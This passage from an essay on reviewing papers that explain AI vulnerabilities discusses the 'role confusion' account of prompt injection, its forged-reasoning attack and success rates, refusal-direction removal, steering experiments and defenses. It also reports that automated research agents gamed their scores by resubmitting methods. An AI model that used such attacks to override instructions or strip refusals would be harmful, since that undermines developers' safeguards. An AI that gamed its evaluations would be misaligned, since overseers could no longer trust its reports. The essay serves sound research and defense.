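The paper should therefore say which models and attacks the explanation covers and what result would count against it. The title and abstract should claim no more than that. Arditi and colleagues' experiments were sound, but the word "single" in their title claimed too much. Reviewers shouldn't require an explanation to cover every model, because a narrow one can still help someone who runs a model it covers.

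### Defenders can measure or change something

Developers could count and delete duplicates, but nobody knew how to prevent Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries in a deep network. This difference was probably the main factor in how quickly a remedy followed, although the sample is too biased to prove it.

A good paper says what a defender could count, monitor or alter, and what access they would need to do so. A reviewer can reasonably ask for a paragraph on this, but not for a working defense.

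### It helps defenders more than attackers

Attackers gain little from knowing that duplicated training data causes memorization, but finding the refusal direction gave anyone with an open model an easy way to switch off refusals.

Reviewers should ask who could misuse the result, what they could already do without it, and whether the researchers warned the affected companies. Russinovich published the programs used to attack CounterSteer and argued that their techniques were already public, so withholding the programs would hinder scrutiny more than it would hinder attackers. Reviewers should look for this kind of argument, since nobody can prove that a finding will never be misused. A rule that every explanation must come with a defense would also delay the warning to defenders.

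### What to require and what to reward

To be accepted, an explanatory paper should make a new prediction, intervene on the supposed cause, test the strongest rival explanation and state its limits. Without these, readers can't tell the explanation from speculation. Speculation is still welcome if the authors label it as such. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper that introduced dropout, another training method, for confining its comparison with sexual reproduction to a section called "Motivation".

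Researchers deserve more credit if they edit the cause inside the model, confirm the result on many models, or give defenders something to measure. None of these is required, because "Jailbroken" did none of them and still helped people design attacks and defenses.

Possible misuse should usually affect what the authors release and when, not whether the paper is accepted. But rejection makes sense if the paper would give attackers a serious new ability while barely helping defenders.

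Reviewers should not count a missing defense against a paper that explains a vulnerability. If the paper includes a defense, they should judge it as a separate claim and expect it to be tested against adaptive attacks.

### The role confusion paper at publication

Ye and colleagues did best on new predictions because their probes, trained on ordinary web text, predicted which attacks would succeed. Their forged-reasoning attack, developed mainly on OpenAI models, worked unmodified on GLM-4.6 (92%), Kimi-K2 (84%) and MiniMax-M2 (74%). They also gave defenders a role score to measure.

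The experiments changed the supposed cause by rewording forgeries and varying the declared source of a command. This is enough for acceptance, but they deserve no extra credit here because they never edited the role signal itself.

The researchers' tests of rival explanations were good but incomplete. Even absurd forgeries succeeded, which suggested that persuasion was not the main cause. But the researchers did not separate the effects of writing style and fake formatting, or compare perceived role with other internal signals that might predict success.

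The paper states the sizes of the models probed and the assumptions behind the probes. But its abstract ends by claiming that for a model, "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one." The paper's results contradict this, since the wrong tags lowered user scores. A reviewer should have asked for a weaker claim.

The paper did worst on possible misuse. Its impact statement says that no consequence of the work needs highlighting, yet the released code includes a notebook for trying the attack. The benefit probably still outweighed the harm, because attackers already knew how to imitate a chat system's formatting, and developers gained a way to study the problem. But the paper should have included that argument.

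By these criteria, the paper deserved acceptance and high credit for its predictions and measuring tool. The reviewers should also have asked for a more modest abstract and a proper discussion of misuse.

### What other researchers found next

The lack of an internal edit soon became the main point of dispute. In June 2026, Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them), reproduced the main results in gpt-oss-20b on one consumer graphics card. Mogford then steered the model along the probe's reasoning direction without changing the text, which had little effect on attack success. The method may have been too weak for this result to count against the explanation, because in a control test, steering along a direction built specifically to change compliance also did little.

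Mogford next replaced the model's whole internal representation of each forgery with that of its reworded version. Attack success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much. Because the test covered only 16 harmful requests and one model, Mogford left the question open.

One of the paper's authors replied that the probes measure role perception but don't supply the direction that controls it. The author compared the agent experiment to using an instrumental variable in economics. Changing the framing around a fixed command changes both the role the model perceives and the success rate. This shows causation only if the framing affects success solely through the perceived role. The author argued that any other factor that fits the results would amount to role perception anyway, but conceded that the rewording experiment is harder to defend because rewording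 changes many things at once.

In September, Russinovich reported clearer results, which differed between models. In gpt-oss-20b, steering along the role direction changed how often attacks succeeded, and successful attacks had higher user scores than blocked ones at all 12 layers. In a version of Qwen3-30B, the same steering had no such effect and the scores did not predict success, but another direction, fitted to whether the model obeyed the injection, did control the behavior. A Qwen3-30B model was one of the four Ye and colleagues had probed, so their explanation covers less than their abstract implies.

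The effect of an edit also depends on where in the network it occurs. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, had a Qwen model choose between a weather tool and a calculator. They took the internal states h and h_D from two prompts that needed different tools, and copied only the part of h_D that lies along a role direction d of length 1:

h′ = h + d · (dᵀ(h_D − h))

Copying only the role component at layers 8 to 16 never changed the model's choice of tool, although a probe could already detect the role at those layers. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice 82% to 98% of the time, while copying everything except the role component did so only 4% to 7% of the time. These results measure tool choice rather than obedience to injections, but in a separate test with injections, an edit at layer 24 lowered attack success from 46% to 26%. An edit's failure at an early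 layer is therefore weak evidence that the role signal doesn't matter.

Role confusion did less well in the comparison with rival signals. In Gupta and Tembey's tests, both Attention Tracker and a probe trained to recognize that the model had encountered an injection identified successful attacks better than the adapted role probe. The injection probe scored 0.873 and 0.855 on the two models. These signals may come from different stages of one process, in which a model first mistakes a command for the user's and then pays more attention to it, but nobody has shown this.

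Earlier findings about attention also led to a promising defense. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a learned gate to each attention head, a part of the network that determines which earlier text influences the current token. Each gate reduces or increases the influence of untrusted text on its head. In gpt-oss-20b, the gates lowered the success rate of the strongest trained attacker from 97% to 10%, while a leading defense based on fine-tuning left it at 85%. A separate attack that used the model's internals could still reach a 50% success rate, but it needed about three times as much computation.

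Ye and colleagues had asked whether their role probes could evaluate defenses. Shilov and colleagues used the probes to test their defense after building it. The gated model recognized tool text more accurately and gave injected commands lower user scores. This result is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that better role perception made the model safer.

Role confusion contributed more directly to two other defenses. Edelman and colleagues built their detector by changing how the probes are trained. CounterSteer subtracts a fixed direction from the model's internal state wherever it processes a tool's output. Across five models, this lowered attack success on held-out tests from 21–100% to 0–17%. But only the version for gpt-oss-20b includes the role direction, with a much smaller weight than the direction fitted to behavior. CounterSteer also remained vulnerable to attacks that leave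 the tool unchanged but alter a detail such as a message's recipient. In one search, such attacks succeeded in 13 of 18 cases.

These results support accepting the paper and giving it high credit for the probes. They also confirm that its general claim needed narrowing, because models differ and use structure as well as style. But this is a weak test of the criteria, because it is easy to write criteria that fit known outcomes. For a fairer test, reviewers could score new papers by these criteria and compare the scores with what other groups find a year later.

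### Do these criteria reward tidy stories?

One objection to these criteria is that they favor a paper with one cause and one clean experiment over a paper on a failure with many causes, even though the second may be closer to the truth. The dispute over adversarial images, for example, has probably lasted because several of the proposed causes are real.

Authors may overstate a single cause, especially when reviewers ask whether an explanation beats its rivals. Reviewers can reduce this risk by accepting "both causes contribute" as a result, as long as the authors show how much the failure changes when they remove each cause. Asking for an explanation's limits also helps, because it rewards authors for saying where the explanation fails.

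Reviewers should also give credit for reporting experiments that didn't work. The role confusion paper's author, replying to Mogford, mentioned early steering results that had looked good but turned out not to be robust. Reporting such failures makes a paper less tidy but saves other people time. Mogford set a good example by reporting the failed control and withdrawing the conclusion that depended on it.

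Reviewers are already biased toward impressive presentation. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague's advice to add equations to a paper because they tend to convince reviewers of its technical depth. Lipton and Steinhardt observe that authors often propose several changes to a method without testing which one produced the improvement. Asking for a prediction that could fail guards against persuasive but unsupported explanations better than asking for more theory or components.

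### Is a defense the only real test?

A stricter objection, which is partly right, is that anyone can tell a plausible story about a failure, but only someone who prevents it has shown that they understand it. Removing duplicates both tested an explanation and protected people's data, and this was more convincing than any argument would have been.

But a defense can work for reasons unrelated to the explanation, as batch normalization did in neural network training. Shilov and colleagues' gates work whether or not role confusion is the right account of prompt injection. To count as evidence for an explanation, a defense has to do better than a similar one that doesn't target the supposed cause. ReFAT did this by outperforming ordinary refusal training on the same data.

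CounterSteer shows why it matters to compare a fitted direction with random ones. In one set of attacks, 2.6% succeeded when the model was steered along the fitted direction, compared with 19.1% for random directions of the same strength. This suggests the direction matters, but with only six random directions, the difference was not statistically significant. Some random directions also disrupted ordinary tasks more than the fitted one did, so steering in any direction would probably cause much of the defense's disruption.

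A defense can also fail even when the explanation is right, as the longer window did in the invented filter example. Still, it is fair to give an explanation less credit over time if nobody can use it to measure, change or avoid anything. Reviewers can't apply that test at publication. The most useful evidence at that point is whether the explanation identifies something to work on.

### When remedies become cheap to search for

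The case for asking authors to include a defense may weaken further if AI agents can find defenses by trial and error. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to mitigate ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

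The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score of 1 the new method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of progress on each benchmark, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero. Methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities were rejected.

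For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the failures. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their methods and the researchers could not. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat.

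In this study, "well-characterized" means that researchers can measure the failure, not that anyone has explained it. A benchmark is enough to start the search, and the agents didn't need to know why a model deceives people to make it do so less often. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the reverse too: "Without benchmarks, AARs have nothing to hill-climb against." (AARs are the automated researchers.)

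The agents still benefited from earlier explanations. Their methods against jailbreaks combined safety training with edits to the refusal direction from Arditi and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also ran the agents on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' mistakes. When they removed the literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This suggests that earlier explanations helped, but they ran each version only once, and the literature contains methods as well as explanations. A better test would remove only the explanatory papers and repeat the run several times.

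A search can also find a remedy that works only on what the benchmarks measure. Chen and colleagues found that improving the score on a single benchmark did not produce a method that generalized. Edelman and colleagues' training experiments show how this could happen with prompt injection. If the benchmark contains only misleading content, a search would favor a model that resists it, even if that model now relies on formatting that can be faked. Someone who knows that models use both content and formatting as cues would include both in the benchmark, so a good diagnosis helps people decide what to measure before the search begins.

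Agents may also learn to diagnose failures, but their diagnoses are harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. The risk is greatest for tasks without a clear standard of success, and judging an explanation is often one of them. Chen and colleagues could score every method, yet they still caught their agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a better score by chance.

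If finding remedies comes to take little effort, good diagnoses and measurements may become scarcer than remedies. The study supports this only for failures that researchers can already measure, and mostly in small models that faced fixed tests rather than adaptive attackers. Still, it makes requiring a quick trial defense for acceptance less valuable. Reviewers would do more good by asking for a reliable way to measure the proposed cause, so that other people, or their agents, could try to reduce it.
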